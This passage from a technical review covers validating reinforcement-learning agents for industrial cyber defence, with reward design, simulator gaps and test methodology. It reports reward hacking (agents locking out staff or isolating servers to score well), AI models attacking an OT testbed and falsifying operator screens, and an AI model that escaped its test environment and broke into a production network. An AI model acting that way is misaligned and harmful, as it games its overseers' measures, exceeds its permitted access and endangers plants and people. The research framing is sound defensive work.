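A dense reward, such as the standard CAGE-2 reward, gives the agent feedback at almost every step. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the defender loses 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary machine, and 1 point per turn for each server, on which the attacker has administrator rights. The defender also loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the operational server and 1 point each time it restores a machine itself. One disruption therefore counts the same as ten restores, or as a hundred turns in which the attacker has administrator rights on one ordinary machine.

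Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well without doing what the developer intended. Suppose a developer deducts a point for every account an intruder uses but forgets to penalise locking out staff. The agent can lock every account in the first step and keep a perfect score to the end of the episode, even though no operator can log in to an HMI. CAGE-2 guards against a similar problem by always leaving the attacker a foothold on one user machine that the defender cannot restore, which rules out some trivial defences.

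Wilson, Menzies and colleagues report what may be a milder case. In one test, their defenders received no alerts, yet nearly every episode ended in a draw, and the average outcome was 0.50 on a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win). The average reward was −4.9, compared with 0.98 with perfect alerts. In IPMSRL, containing a machine stops an infection from spreading but also takes the machine out of service. The defenders could have been drawing by keeping much of the ship's network contained, and counting the machines in service would show whether they were.

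A sparse reward comes only when the network reaches a defined good or bad condition, so the developer has fewer penalties to weigh against one another. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared three sparse rewards with two dense ones. Most of their experiments used Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, which they set up as a chain of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker enters at a fixed point, attacks in 90% of steps and never fails. They also used MiniCAGE, a faster and corrected version of CAGE-2, with the BLine attacker. They trained 25 agents for each set-up and tested each agent over 1,000 episodes.

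Because the rewards differ, they could not serve as a common measure. Bates and colleagues instead counted compromised machines in the middle and at the end of each step, and took the higher count. The usual end-of-step count misses a machine that the attacker compromises and the defender restores within the same step.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
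| Sparse: +1 while the network is in a good state | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: −1 when the worst outcome occurs | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse: both of these | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested | not tested |
| Dense: penalties for compromises and for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

*Compromised machines per step; lower is better. The Yawning Titan figures are for agents that could also place decoys.*

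On the simple chain, the two rewards given for a clean network performed best by a wide margin. The reward that only punishes the worst outcome did badly because that outcome becomes rare as the defender improves, which leaves the agent little to learn from. On MiniCAGE the advantage shrank to about a tenth of a machine, and in the worst 5% of cases the standard dense reward did better. Agents trained on the first sparse reward let the attacker gain administrator rights on far fewer servers and operational machines, but they also allowed 0.28 disruptions of the operational server per episode, against 0.03 with the dense reward. If that server ran a turbine, its owner would presumably prefer the agent trained on the dense reward, which had learned to avoid disruption from a penalty of 10.

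Results can also vary widely between training runs. On the 50-machine chain, with attacker and defender moving in an unpredictable order, agents trained on the best sparse reward left an average of 18 machines compromised, while the best of the 25 agents left 0.94. A developer who reports only the best run may have found a very good agent, but that result is a poor guide to what the next retraining will produce.

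For a plant, the case for sparse rewards depends heavily on how a good state is defined. If the definition requires only that no machine is compromised, the account-locking agent earns the full reward under a sparse scheme too. The definition should also require that the process is running and that operators can see and control it. A simulator can check these conditions during training because it has access to the true state, even though the agent does not.

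### Two earlier industrial studies and what followed

In *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems*, Mern, Hatch and colleagues (2021) simulated a plant with 33 computers and 50 PLCs. The attacker begins on one computer and follows a randomised script towards the PLCs, which it tries to disrupt or destroy. Each step represents an hour, and an episode can last 5,000 steps, or about 208 days. As in the water-tank study, the agent bases its decisions on a belief about each machine, which a separate filter computes from alerts.

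When the agent decides what to do with one machine, its neural network uses a technique called attention to calculate how much weight to give the condition of every other machine. All machines of the same type share one set of parameters, so the network, unlike Le and Stadler's, can handle another workstation without getting larger.

Mern and colleagues found that feedback was so sparse over such long episodes that the agent learned nothing useful until they added a shaping reward, a training bonus for reducing the number of compromised machines. The bonus depends on the change in that number, so the agent loses reward when a machine is compromised and gains reward when it cleans the machine. This prevents it from accumulating reward by letting the same machine be compromised repeatedly. Bates and colleagues used 100-step episodes that began with a clean or nearly clean network, which made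 the sparse reward much easier to find.

The learned agent was compared with an automated playbook that had a fixed response to each type of alert. Over 100 simulated attacks, neither defender lost a PLC. The agent had a lower average disruption cost than the playbook (0.15 versus 0.21) and left slightly fewer computers compromised (0.56 versus 0.63). Against a more aggressive attacker that neither had been built for, the agent again lost no PLCs, while the playbook lost 0.45 on average. But a defender that acted largely at random also protected every PLC in the main test, at a disruption cost of 0.60. Protecting the PLCs from the standard attacker was evidently not very hard, and the agent's achievement in that test was to do it with less disruption.

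The second study, *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), made IPMSRL harder for the defender. In its hard setting, each machine has a 3% chance of a false alert at every step, a quarter of real alerts go missing, and alerts from the early stages of an attack arrive up to two steps late. A quarter of the defender's actions fail. The researchers trained agents with PPO, the algorithm used for the water-tank agent, and compared two training aids.

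Action masking sets the probability of certain actions to almost zero so that the agent wastes less time on pointless moves. The masks here prevent the agent from containing or cleaning a machine that has no alert, cleaning a machine before containing it, or starting a second action on a machine while the first is under way. Curriculum learning starts with an easy version of the task and raises the difficulty in stages, here after 850,000 and 1.7 million of the 2.5 million steps.

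| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| PPO alone | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| PPO with masking | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| PPO with curriculum | – | – | −0.569 |
| PPO with both | – | – | 0.137 |

*Average reward per episode; higher is better.*

Plain PPO lost to seven lines of hand-written rules at every level of difficulty. With masking, the agent still did worse than the rules in the easy and medium settings but beat them in the hard one, perhaps because the rules cannot tell a false alert from a real one. Omitting a rule-based baseline can therefore make a mediocre agent look good. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) describes a similar outcome in a CAGE evaluation, where carefully engineered rules beat the submitted learned agents, partly because the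 rules handled invalid actions properly.

Masks also have drawbacks. An infected machine whose alert went missing looks the same as a healthy one, and the masked agent cannot contain it on suspicion. Wilson and colleagues point out that the masks must also run alongside the agent after training. Validators must therefore check the masks too. These masks mainly serve to speed up learning, and masks meant as safety barriers would need stricter rules.

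Both studies were done only in simulation. In 2026, Le and Stadler went further by using measured traffic and running trials on an emulator, though for a much smaller plant. Other recent work concerns power grids. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) uses constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent must stay within set limits while it collects reward. *ROAM* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to moving-target defence, which keeps altering a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Attacker models have changed less. Mern and colleagues called in 2021 for training against opponents that learn, but the three attackers in Le and Stadler's study still follow fixed rules.

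### Simulator, emulator or learned model

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) tried to combine an emulator's real software with a simulator's speed. Their agent learns a model of the network from emulator runs and does most of its practice inside that model.

They built an emulated office network of eight machines and ran eight copies of it at once. In each round, the current strategy plays one episode of 100 five-second steps on every copy. The program then fits its model to all the recordings so far, improves the strategy on continuations the model generates from recorded situations, and returns to the emulator. Three days allow at most about 4,150 emulator episodes, compared with the 50,000 simulated ones in the water-tank study. The model separates the effects of the defender's actions from the activity of ordinary users. Without this, the agent might attribute a drop in alerts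 to its own action when a user had simply logged off. A separate part learns to predict the attacker's next move.

Du and Kiekintveld scored the agents by episode loss, so scores closer to zero are better. FOE-Dreamer scored −48 against a cautious attacker that withdraws when it suspects a decoy, and −38 against a bolder one. Rainbow, a standard algorithm that learns from experience without a model, scored −102 and −76 in the same three days. Expert-written rules scored −138 and −88, and doing nothing scored −178 and −285. A simpler version of FOE-Dreamer that kept the learned model but dropped the separation and the attacker prediction scored −78 and −58, so a good part of FOE-Dreamer's lead over Rainbow comes from having a model.

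The comparison is not quite even, because FOE-Dreamer's training data included the attacker's true actions and Rainbow's did not. More importantly, none of the other methods used the usual approach of training in a fast simulator and then moving to the emulator. The results show that learning a model makes better use of three days on an emulator, but not whether it beats that approach.

Du and Kiekintveld use "operational networks" in their paper's title to mean an emulated network with real software and scripted users, and they state that they do not mean a production network. The emulated network contains web servers, a database and workstations, but no PLC and no physical process. The two attackers are scripts, and the agent faced both in training.

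The method would be even harder to apply to a slower plant. With the water-tank emulator's 30-second steps, eight copies would yield only about 690 episodes in three days. Some of the learned behaviour would also cause problems there. Before the agent had identified which attacker it faced, it sometimes switched back and forth between isolating and rebooting a machine, which disrupted users for no benefit. It also learned to choose isolation when the two actions were otherwise equal, because isolation took effect in under a second and a reboot took two to six. On an HMI, the agent would learn to avoid isolation only if the reward penalised the operators' loss of view.

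## Checking the simulator and its attacks against real data

Du and Kiekintveld's agent learned to prefer isolation over rebooting because isolation was a few seconds faster on their emulator. That preference could be wrong at a plant where a technician has to approve every new firewall rule, which would slow isolation down. A trained strategy depends on many such details of its training environment, most of which nobody chose deliberately. A validator has to find out which of them hold at the plant.

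### Two sources of mismatch

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including the people who use it and attack it. This gap would not exist if an agent could train on the production network with real users and real attackers. The modelling gap arises when a developer turns the network into a reinforcement-learning problem by deciding which numbers the agent receives, which actions it can choose, how long a step lasts and what earns reward. An agent that receives only one bit per machine would train poorly even on a perfect copy of a waterworks.

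| Gap | Component | How it can go wrong for a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation | Network and hosts | The simulated PLC tolerates any scan; the real one stops responding when it gets unexpected packets |
| Virtualisation | Users and attackers | No simulated contractor ever loads a new PLC program |
| Modelling | Observations | The agent receives the intruder's position, which no sensor at the plant can supply |
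| Modelling | Actions | "Reset HMI" is one command in training; at the plant, someone also has to log in and reopen the operator screens |
| Modelling | Time | Each side makes one move per step; a real intruder can send ten commands while a machine reboots |
| Modelling | Reward | Isolating two HMIs costs twice as much as isolating one, although losing both leaves the operators blind |

Moving from a simulator to an emulator narrows the virtualisation gap but can leave the modelling gap unchanged. Le and Stadler used the same six packet counts and seven actions in both environments. Their emulator trials could therefore expose errors in the simulated traffic, but were much less suited to testing whether those counts and actions are enough to defend a plant.

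### Impossible observations and instant actions

Hicks and colleagues call an observation "magic" if the agent could not obtain it outside the virtual environment. The clearest example is a list of compromised machines taken straight from the simulator's internal state. An observation can also be magic because it arrives too early. A simulator may deliver every alert in the same step as the event, while a real log server collects records from a remote pumping station every few minutes. For each input, the validator should ask the developer which device supplies it, how late it arrives, and what the agent receives when that device is offline.

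Developers can also give the agent too little information. An operator who notices a burst of traffic to a PLC can check whether a contractor has a work permit for that hour, but an agent that receives only traffic counts cannot. Many plants keep the maintenance schedule in digital form and could add it to the agent's input.

Simulators can also misrepresent timing, because in many of them the attacker and the defender take turns. If an intruder breaks into an HMI and the defender always moves next, the defender can reset the HMI before the intruder sends any commands, whereas a real intruder could send one within a second of getting in. Hicks and colleagues report that turn-taking has a considerable effect on what agents learn. Developers who keep it to make training manageable should test how sensitive the finished strategy is to the order of moves.

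The effect of the discount factor also depends on the length of a step. Le and Stadler's factor of 0.99 per 30-second step halves the weight of a cost after about 35 minutes. With the one-hour steps of Mern and colleagues, the same factor would halve it after almost three days. A developer who copies the factor to a simulator with a different step length therefore changes how far ahead the agent plans.

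In most simulators, including the water-tank model, actions take effect at once. If rebooting the HMI took four minutes, eight steps would pass before it came back, enough time for an intruder to corrupt a tank through another host. An agent that has never experienced a failed reset also has no reason to check whether one worked. Adding random failures, as in Wilson and colleagues' hardest setting, is an easy improvement. Hicks and colleagues add that the agent should be able to tell from later observations whether its action succeeded. They point to R3ACE as a way to model durations, because its events happen at their own times instead of in steps, though it has so far been applied only to a very small problem.

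Leaving users out of the simulation does the most direct harm, because cutting connections then disturbs no one, and the agent may learn to defend the network by shutting much of it down. Regular traffic, such as an HMI polling a PLC, is easy to script. Legitimate activity that resembles an attack is harder, for example a vendor updating a PLC program, an engineer scanning the network to make an inventory, or a database requesting a day of missed readings after an outage. Hicks and colleagues recommend building such behaviour from real logs, or at least checking it against them.

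### New actions in CybORG

CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, is an example of how hard it is to add realism after a simulator is built. According to Hicks and colleagues, the developers of Cyberwheel, a newer environment, first tried to extend the CAGE-2 version of CybORG and then started afresh. Their complaints included a network layout that is hard to change, inadequate attackers, observations that scale badly to larger networks, and no emulator to check results against. Cyberwheel has an emulator and builds the agent's observations from the output of existing detection tools.

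Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, kept CybORG and changed what the defender can do. They removed six actions that set up decoys, along with a monitoring action that the simulator performs after every step anyway. They added three:

- Patch raises a machine's patch score, which starts at 0 and is the probability that an exploit against the machine fails. Each use adds 0.3, and each exploit attempt by the attacker takes away 0.35.
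- Isolate disconnects a machine. It blocks the attacker's scans and exploits but leaves any malware in place.
- Unisolate reconnects the machine, and an intruder who was on it can carry on.

The persistence of malware is an improvement because the agent has to learn to clean a machine before reconnecting it. Tholl and colleagues trained a PPO agent in the old and new versions of the simulator. It settled on roughly equally good strategies in both, and they conclude that a simulator can become more realistic without becoming harder to learn from. However, they measured how well the agent trained and did not compare either version with an emulated or real network, so the result does not show whether the sim-to-real gap became smaller.

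The gap between the simulator and real systems may have grown in two respects. Tholl and colleagues add each machine's patch score, the exact probability that the next exploit will fail, to the agent's input. No vulnerability scanner can supply that probability. The score also drops whenever the attacker tries an exploit, so on a patched machine the agent could use the drop to detect every attempt without false alarms. A validator could test for this by freezing the score at its value after the last patch and checking whether the agent's performance collapses.

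The other concern is the size of the isolation penalty. The agent loses 0.5 for isolating a machine in the operational part of the network, while the standard CAGE-2 reward subtracts 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server. An isolated server cannot be disrupted. Even if the penalty applies at every step, isolating the server for a whole 32-step episode loses the agent 16, which is less than it would lose from two disruptions. The agent might therefore learn to take the server offline itself, which would be an outage if this were a SCADA server running a pipeline.

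### How a wrong alert rate misleads the agent

An error in the simulated traffic reaches the agent's decisions through its belief. Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alert when a workstation sends unusual commands to a PLC. Before any alert, the agent gives a 1% probability to the workstation being compromised. On a compromised workstation, the alert fires in 80% of steps. In the simulator, it also fires in 1% of steps on a healthy workstation. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a compromise ($C$) after an alert ($A$):

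$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \text{healthy})\,P(\text{healthy})} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 45\%$$

Now suppose that at the plant, engineers' ordinary work triggers the alert in 8% of steps on a healthy workstation. The correct probability is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.08 \times 0.99} \approx 9\%$$

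A second alert in the next step makes the error worse. If the alerts are independent and the workstation's condition does not change between them, the agent's belief rises to 98% when it should be 50%. An agent that resets the workstation after two alerts in a row would do so about once every three and a half days in an intruder-free simulation with 30-second steps, but about 17 times a day at the plant.

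Correcting the average rate would not be enough, because false alerts tend to come in bunches. An engineer who triggers one alert is probably still working 30 seconds later and may trigger another. If half of false alerts are followed by another, the second alert is weak evidence, and the correct probability of an attack after two alerts is only 14%. A filter that treats the alerts as independent would calculate 50%, even with the right average rate.

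Overestimating the false-alarm rate makes the agent slow to respond. If the developer assumes a rate of 8% and the plant's true rate is 1%, the agent's belief that an intruder is present will be 9% after the first alert when it should be 45%, and the agent may wait while the intruder moves on to the PLCs.

### The shortage of recorded attacks

Developers need recordings of real plants under attack to set such rates correctly, and hardly any are public. *Simulation of multi-stage attack and defense mechanisms in smart grids* (Sen, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shortage mainly to confidentiality and restricted access. Some evidence is also destroyed, as when the factory reset at the Polish heat plant erased the controllers' logs. Investigators may publish a detailed account of how an intruder moved, as CERT Polska did, but developers can't derive packet counts or false-alert rates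 from it.

Researchers therefore turn to public datasets. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) classifies the 83 datasets covered by 18 earlier reviews and comparisons. Only 13 of them come from systems in everyday operation, and these are of little help for a plant. Four contain energy or building data, and the classification lists no attack tactics for them. The other nine come from general Internet of Things devices. None of the 83 is a recording of an attack on a working industrial plant. Of the 29 datasets the paper groups under industrial control, 22 come from physical testbeds, where researchers staged the attacks.

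The staged attacks also mainly cover the end of an intrusion. In 85.5% of the datasets, the attacker disrupts the process or the equipment that protects it. Only 8.4% follow an intruder across the boundary between the office and control networks. A response agent is most useful earlier, while the intruder is still moving between machines, so data are scarcest for the stage that matters most for its observation model. The datasets also contain almost no direct evidence from sensors and actuators, which are at level 0 of the Purdue model. These percentages describe only the datasets included in earlier reviews, and Kampourakis and colleagues relied on judgement where the original documentation was incomplete.

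Public recordings can also be poorly labelled. Dobler, Hellwig and colleagues (2024) compared them by attack type and complexity in *Systematic review and characterisation of malicious industrial network traffic datasets*. According to Kampourakis and colleagues' summary, they found a recurring problem: dataset creators label traffic by its address. If every packet from the attacker's computer counts as malicious, a detector can score very well just by recognising that computer. A developer who uses the detection rate from such a test in a simulator will give the agent far better alerts than the plant can supply.

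Even an excellent recording contains only what happened given the defenders' actions at the time, so it cannot show what would have happened after a reset they did not perform. This limit matters more for response than for detection. Developers can use the recording to check the observation model, but to check how actions change the network, they need an environment in which they can carry out those actions.

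### When the attacker is an AI agent

The recorded attacks were also designed by people, and AI agents can now attack industrial networks by themselves. In October 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen published a test of such attacks on a Virginia testbed that imitates a manufacturing plant. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes hundreds of IT and OT devices in layered zones, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The AI models received no information about the plant except its subnet boundaries. They met every objective across eight scenarios, which *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports. In the last scenario, they took control of the arm and moved it. The fastest reported run took a little over 16 minutes from the first break-in at the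 perimeter to activity in the control zone.

Whether a simulated attacker can represent the AI attacker depends partly on the length of the simulator's time steps. In the water-tank model, sixteen minutes is 32 steps and the intruder can corrupt a tank in five steps, so the AI attacker is not too fast for the model to represent. In Mern and colleagues' simulator, each step lasts an hour, so the AI attacker could get from the perimeter to the control zone between two of the defender's decisions.

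Behaviour after a failure is harder to reproduce. In the SCADA scenario, a model first edited the wrong copy of the operator interface and noticed that the screens had not changed. It then listed the live sessions, found code it could edit, rebuilt its attack and took over the control room's display. A scripted attacker whose exploit fails usually retries it or moves to the next step on its list. Pogorelec reports that firewalls, segmentation and endpoint tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another way.

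The test also revealed attack routes that a simple network model omits. One SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so breaking into the gateway gave access to all of them. The model identified a way to send these controllers real commands and at the same time "make the operator screens lie". An agent that relies on process readings would receive the same false data. Sen and colleagues simulated this kind of deception on a power grid. By changing a few measurements, their attacker raised the apparent flow on one line from 4.8 to 8.8 megawatts, falsely indicating an overload. An observation model that covers only noise and missing alerts does not account for readings falsified by an intruder.

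The individual techniques, however, were mostly familiar. According to Pogorelec, the models relied largely on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, as a skilled engineer could. The existing catalogue of attack techniques is therefore still useful to a developer, who needs to change the simulated attacker's pace, its persistence after a failure, and its ability to use several devices at once.

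One laboratory test cannot show how often such attacks succeed. The 16 minutes come from a single run, and the models had to pause for human approval before any physical action. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports a larger test by the security company Frenos, which asked ten models to plan complete attacks using information about industrial targets. In 2,520 attempts, three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos considers frontier models succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time. The strongest US open-weight model, which anyone can download, succeeded 5.2% of the time. The models only planned these attacks, but their success rates vary so widely that there is no typical AI attacker to simulate, so a validator needs at least a weak one and a strong one.

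There is less evidence of AI attacks on control systems outside the laboratory. Pogorelec describes an intrusion into Mexican government networks, reported by Dragos in May, in which commercial AI identified a water-sector management interface as a route towards OT. There was no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), an AI model escaped its test environment in July and broke into another organisation's production network, though not an industrial one.

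Sabin adds that industrial equipment can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack disrupts operations, which matters for simulating any attacker, human or AI. In the water-tank model, only deliberate tampering affects a tank, so scanning is harmless. If a scan can stop a real PLC, waiting for more evidence is more dangerous than the agent has learned.

### A procedure for comparing simulator and plant

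The first comparison uses a recording of the plant's normal traffic and logs, without a staged attack. The recording should preferably cover several weeks and include maintenance, a start-up and a shift change. The validator replays it through the software that calculates the agent's observations. If the software cannot calculate an input from the recording, the plant does not supply the necessary data, and the developer has to remove that input or install a sensor that supplies it. If no intruder was present, the estimated probability that a machine is compromised should also stay low throughout. Where it rises, the validator can look up what the staff were doing at the time.

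Next, the validator compares the recording with simulated traffic from an intruder-free run. It should compare whole distributions, not just averages, because an agent reacts to unusual values. A simple measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of real status messages arrive more than two seconds late and only 5% of simulated ones do, the gap is at least 25 percentage points. The validator should check separately whether alerts come in bunches. If 1% of steps produce an alert and there are 120 steps an hour, the average hour has 1.2 alerts, and the hourly count would have a variance of about 1.2 if alerts were independent. A variance of 10 would mean that alerts come in bunches and that the belief filter will overreact to them.

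The amount of data limits what this comparison can establish. One day has 2,880 steps of 30 seconds. At a rate of 1%, that gives about 29 false alerts, enough to place the true rate roughly between 0.6% and 1.4%. The range is wider if the alerts are clustered. Even a precise rate from a quiet day doesn't show the rate during maintenance, so the validator should compare each operating condition separately.

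Delays after the agent's own actions do not appear in ordinary traffic. A planned outage is a good time to measure them, because staff will be rebooting machines anyway and can time how long an HMI takes to restart and reconnect to its PLCs.

The third comparison replays known attacks in the simulator and on a testbed or emulator, never on the running plant. Sen and colleagues did this with a small laboratory power grid in Aachen that has solar and battery inverters, three adjustable loads and a control centre. They first set the simulator's parameters using measurements of the laboratory network. A message's round trip took 343 microseconds between two laptops and about 540 to an inverter's control device. They then ran four scenarios in both environments: normal operation, an attack that diverts traffic by faking network addresses, and two attacks that flood a device with messages. In the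 laboratory, the flood reached about 120,000 messages per second and cut the control centre off from its remote devices. During the attacks, the power drawn through the local substation sometimes exceeded 40 kilowatts, compared with peaks below 30 in normal operation.

The simulated power curves behaved much like the measured ones, though Sen and colleagues describe the agreement only in words and give no measure of the error. They attribute the small differences to delays in the physical devices, and advise calibrating against measurements instead of values from the literature. Their check is a good model for others, but it covers only part of what the simulator is for. The laboratory attacks all interrupt communication, whereas the simulator is meant to generate intrusions that move in several stages from the office network to the field devices. These simulated intrusions also include a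 chance that each break-in succeeds, which the laboratory runs did not measure.

For a longer attack, the validator should compare the two environments step by step, recording whether each step succeeds, how long it takes and which alerts it triggers. Hicks and colleagues recommend the approach of NASimEmu, whose simulator and emulator share one interface, so that developers can check simulated attacks against real software. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, reports that reconstructing an attack of more than 100 steps would typically take weeks, but that its AI tool ALOHA helped defend a simulated water treatment plant against one in three hours. If the tool works as well elsewhere, a validator could replay many more incidents than before, including the attack on the Polish heat plant. A simulator would fail that comparison at the start if it could not represent a direct connection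 from a cellular router to a PLC.

Some parameters will remain uncertain, and the validator should vary each over its plausible range to see which ones matter. In the alert example, with the detection rate fixed at 80%, raising the false-alert rate from 1% to 8% lowers the correct belief after two independent alerts from 98% to 50%. With the false-alert rate fixed at 8%, raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% increases that belief only from 44% to 56%. The first weeks of measurement should therefore go to the false-alert rate. The validator should vary the attacker's pace over an even wider range, from the 16 minutes of the Booz Allen run to the week of reconnaissance at the Polish plant.

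The people who run the later tests should get a written record of any remaining mismatches between the simulation and the real data. Each entry should include the difference, whether it would make the agent too eager or too slow to act, and a test that could settle it. For the water-tank plant, one entry would be that the simulated packet counts don't reflect the effect of a reset. Another would be that no one knows how the plant's PLCs react to an aggressive scan. Testing this requires a spare controller of the same model and firmware on a test bench.

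## Testing a trained strategy in simulation

The record of mismatches gives testers a list of conditions to try, from slow resets to bursts of false alerts. They should try these in simulation first, but they can learn little from the results until they know exactly which agent they are testing and how well it performs under familiar conditions.

### Freezing the agent

Testers begin by switching learning off and storing a copy of everything that shapes the agent's decisions: the neural network, the belief filter with its model of the attacker, any action masks, and the software that calculates the inputs. If a developer later corrects one of these, testers start the tests again because the earlier results came from a different agent.

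The frozen copy must also include the rule that turns the network's probabilities into actions. The program can draw an action at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) compares the two using KEEP, a published defender for the CAGE-4 benchmark. In CAGE-4, five agents jointly protect a simulated company network for 500 steps. On the same 100 scenarios, KEEP's average score fell from −187 when it drew its actions at random to −552 when it always took the most probable one. A plant engineer might prefer the second mode because its decisions are repeatable, so testers should ask which mode the plant will run.

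### Comparing it with simpler defenders

A run with no defence shows how much loss a strategy could prevent. In CAGE-4, the best score is zero and doing nothing scores about −6,600, so KEEP avoids roughly 97% of the loss. The same run also shows whether the attacker works. In the experiments behind *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a fault impaired the automated attacker for several rounds, and the researchers attributed its poor results to good defence. They were running only learned agents and one hand-written defender at the time. A run without a defender would probably have exposed the fault.

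*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* reports several other comparisons on CAGE-4:

| Defender | Average score | Average of the worst 10% | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 |
| Random valid actions | −5,149 | −6,737 | 426 |
| Simple rule that reacts to every alert | −8,124 | −10,456 | 116 |
| Learned from reward alone | −3,979 | −5,864 | 355 |
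| Learned with limits on disruption | −6,992 | −9,694 | 16 |

Acting at random scores more than 1,600 points better than doing nothing. An agent that scored −5,000 would therefore look useful compared with an undefended network, even if it had learned almost nothing. The simple rule scores worse than no defence, so almost any agent could look successful if a developer compared it only with that rule. Some hand-written rules do better. The best hand-written defender in the CAGE-4 competition scored −113, while the best learned one scored −193.

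The agent in the last row had a limit of 50 restores per episode and exceeded it in only 0.3% of episodes, but it scored no better than doing nothing, which never exceeds the limit. The study attributes this to safe operation reducing security. Yet H-MARL Expert, the other CAGE-4 defender with public code, averages 37 restores per episode and a score of about −136 in Rice and colleagues' tests, so the limit doesn't by itself rule out a good defence. The limited agent trained for only 200 episodes, which may explain more of its poor score than the limit does.

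The last baseline is the plant's own playbook, written as a program. It needs the same inputs and actions as the agent. Otherwise the agent may win because it has better information, even if its decisions are no better.

### Repeating the training

In their review *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) checked 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security for 11 methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Two thirds of the papers did not adequately analyse how results vary between training runs, including 38 that did not address it at all. In 71%, there was incomplete or no evidence that training had settled before it stopped.

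These counts include partial cases, so 5.8 pitfalls do not mean 5.8 serious errors. Two reviewers judged each paper separately and agreed on 81.5% of their initial verdicts, so the figures depend a fair amount on judgement. The review covers only prominent or frequently cited papers and excludes systems with several learning agents, such as the CAGE-4 defenders. Seven papers concern autonomous network defence and four cyber-physical systems. The review provides good evidence about research habits in security, but little evidence about plants in particular.

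McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Rice and colleagues show why one run is not enough. They repaired faults in KEEP's training program and trained the agent from scratch three times. The best run averaged −190, about the same as the published agent, and the worst averaged −317.

Testing adds its own noise, because an agent that draws its actions at random gets a different result each time. Two tests of the same frozen KEEP on the same 100 scenarios differed by as much as 14.9 points, while fewer than five points separate first and second place on the CAGE-4 leaderboard. The standard error of a 100-episode average was about 6.3 points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,000 episodes. The episodes must also use different scenarios. When run in parallel on 12 processors,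 KEEP's test script uses at most 12 distinct scenarios, however many episodes the tester requests.

If the developer picks the best of 20 agents for the plant, part of that agent's lead over the others is probably luck, so testers should measure its performance again on scenarios the developer did not use to choose it.

### Changing what training held fixed

Testers can change one feature of the simulator at a time while keeping the agent the same. McFadden and colleagues did this in MiniCAGE, which simulates a network of 13 machines, including one critical server. They began by changing whether the attacker or the defender moves first in each step.

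| Order in training | Defender first | Attacker first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender first | −17.2 | −72.7 | −45.5 |
| Attacker first | −21.0 | −15.8 | −18.3 |
| Random order | −19.9 | −28.4 | −24.6 |

*Average score in each test; zero is best.*

The agent that had always moved before the attacker scored −72.7 when the order was reversed, down from −17.2. Each disruption of the critical server loses 10 points, so the drop is equivalent to between five and six more disruptions per episode, though smaller penalties may account for some of it. The agent may have learned to put a countermeasure in place just before an expected attack, which is too late if the attacker has already moved.

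Training in random order recovered most of this loss, raising the score from −72.7 to −28.4, but lowered the score by 2.7 points in the familiar order. The agent trained only on the harder assumption, that the attacker moves first, beat the agent trained in random order in two of the three tests and roughly matched it in the third. A real intruder does not wait for a turn, so a developer who has to fix an order would do well to try putting the attacker first.

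The second experiment changed the attacker, using the direct BLine and the wandering Meander.

| Attacker in training | BLine | Meander | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLine | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

*Average score in each test; zero is best.*

The agent trained against BLine scored −19.0 against BLine and −104.1 against Meander. About half of that drop comes from unfamiliarity with Meander. The rest comes from Meander being a harder opponent, since even the agent trained against it scored −61.0. Testers need an agent trained against the new opponent for comparison, or they will attribute the whole drop to the agent they are testing.

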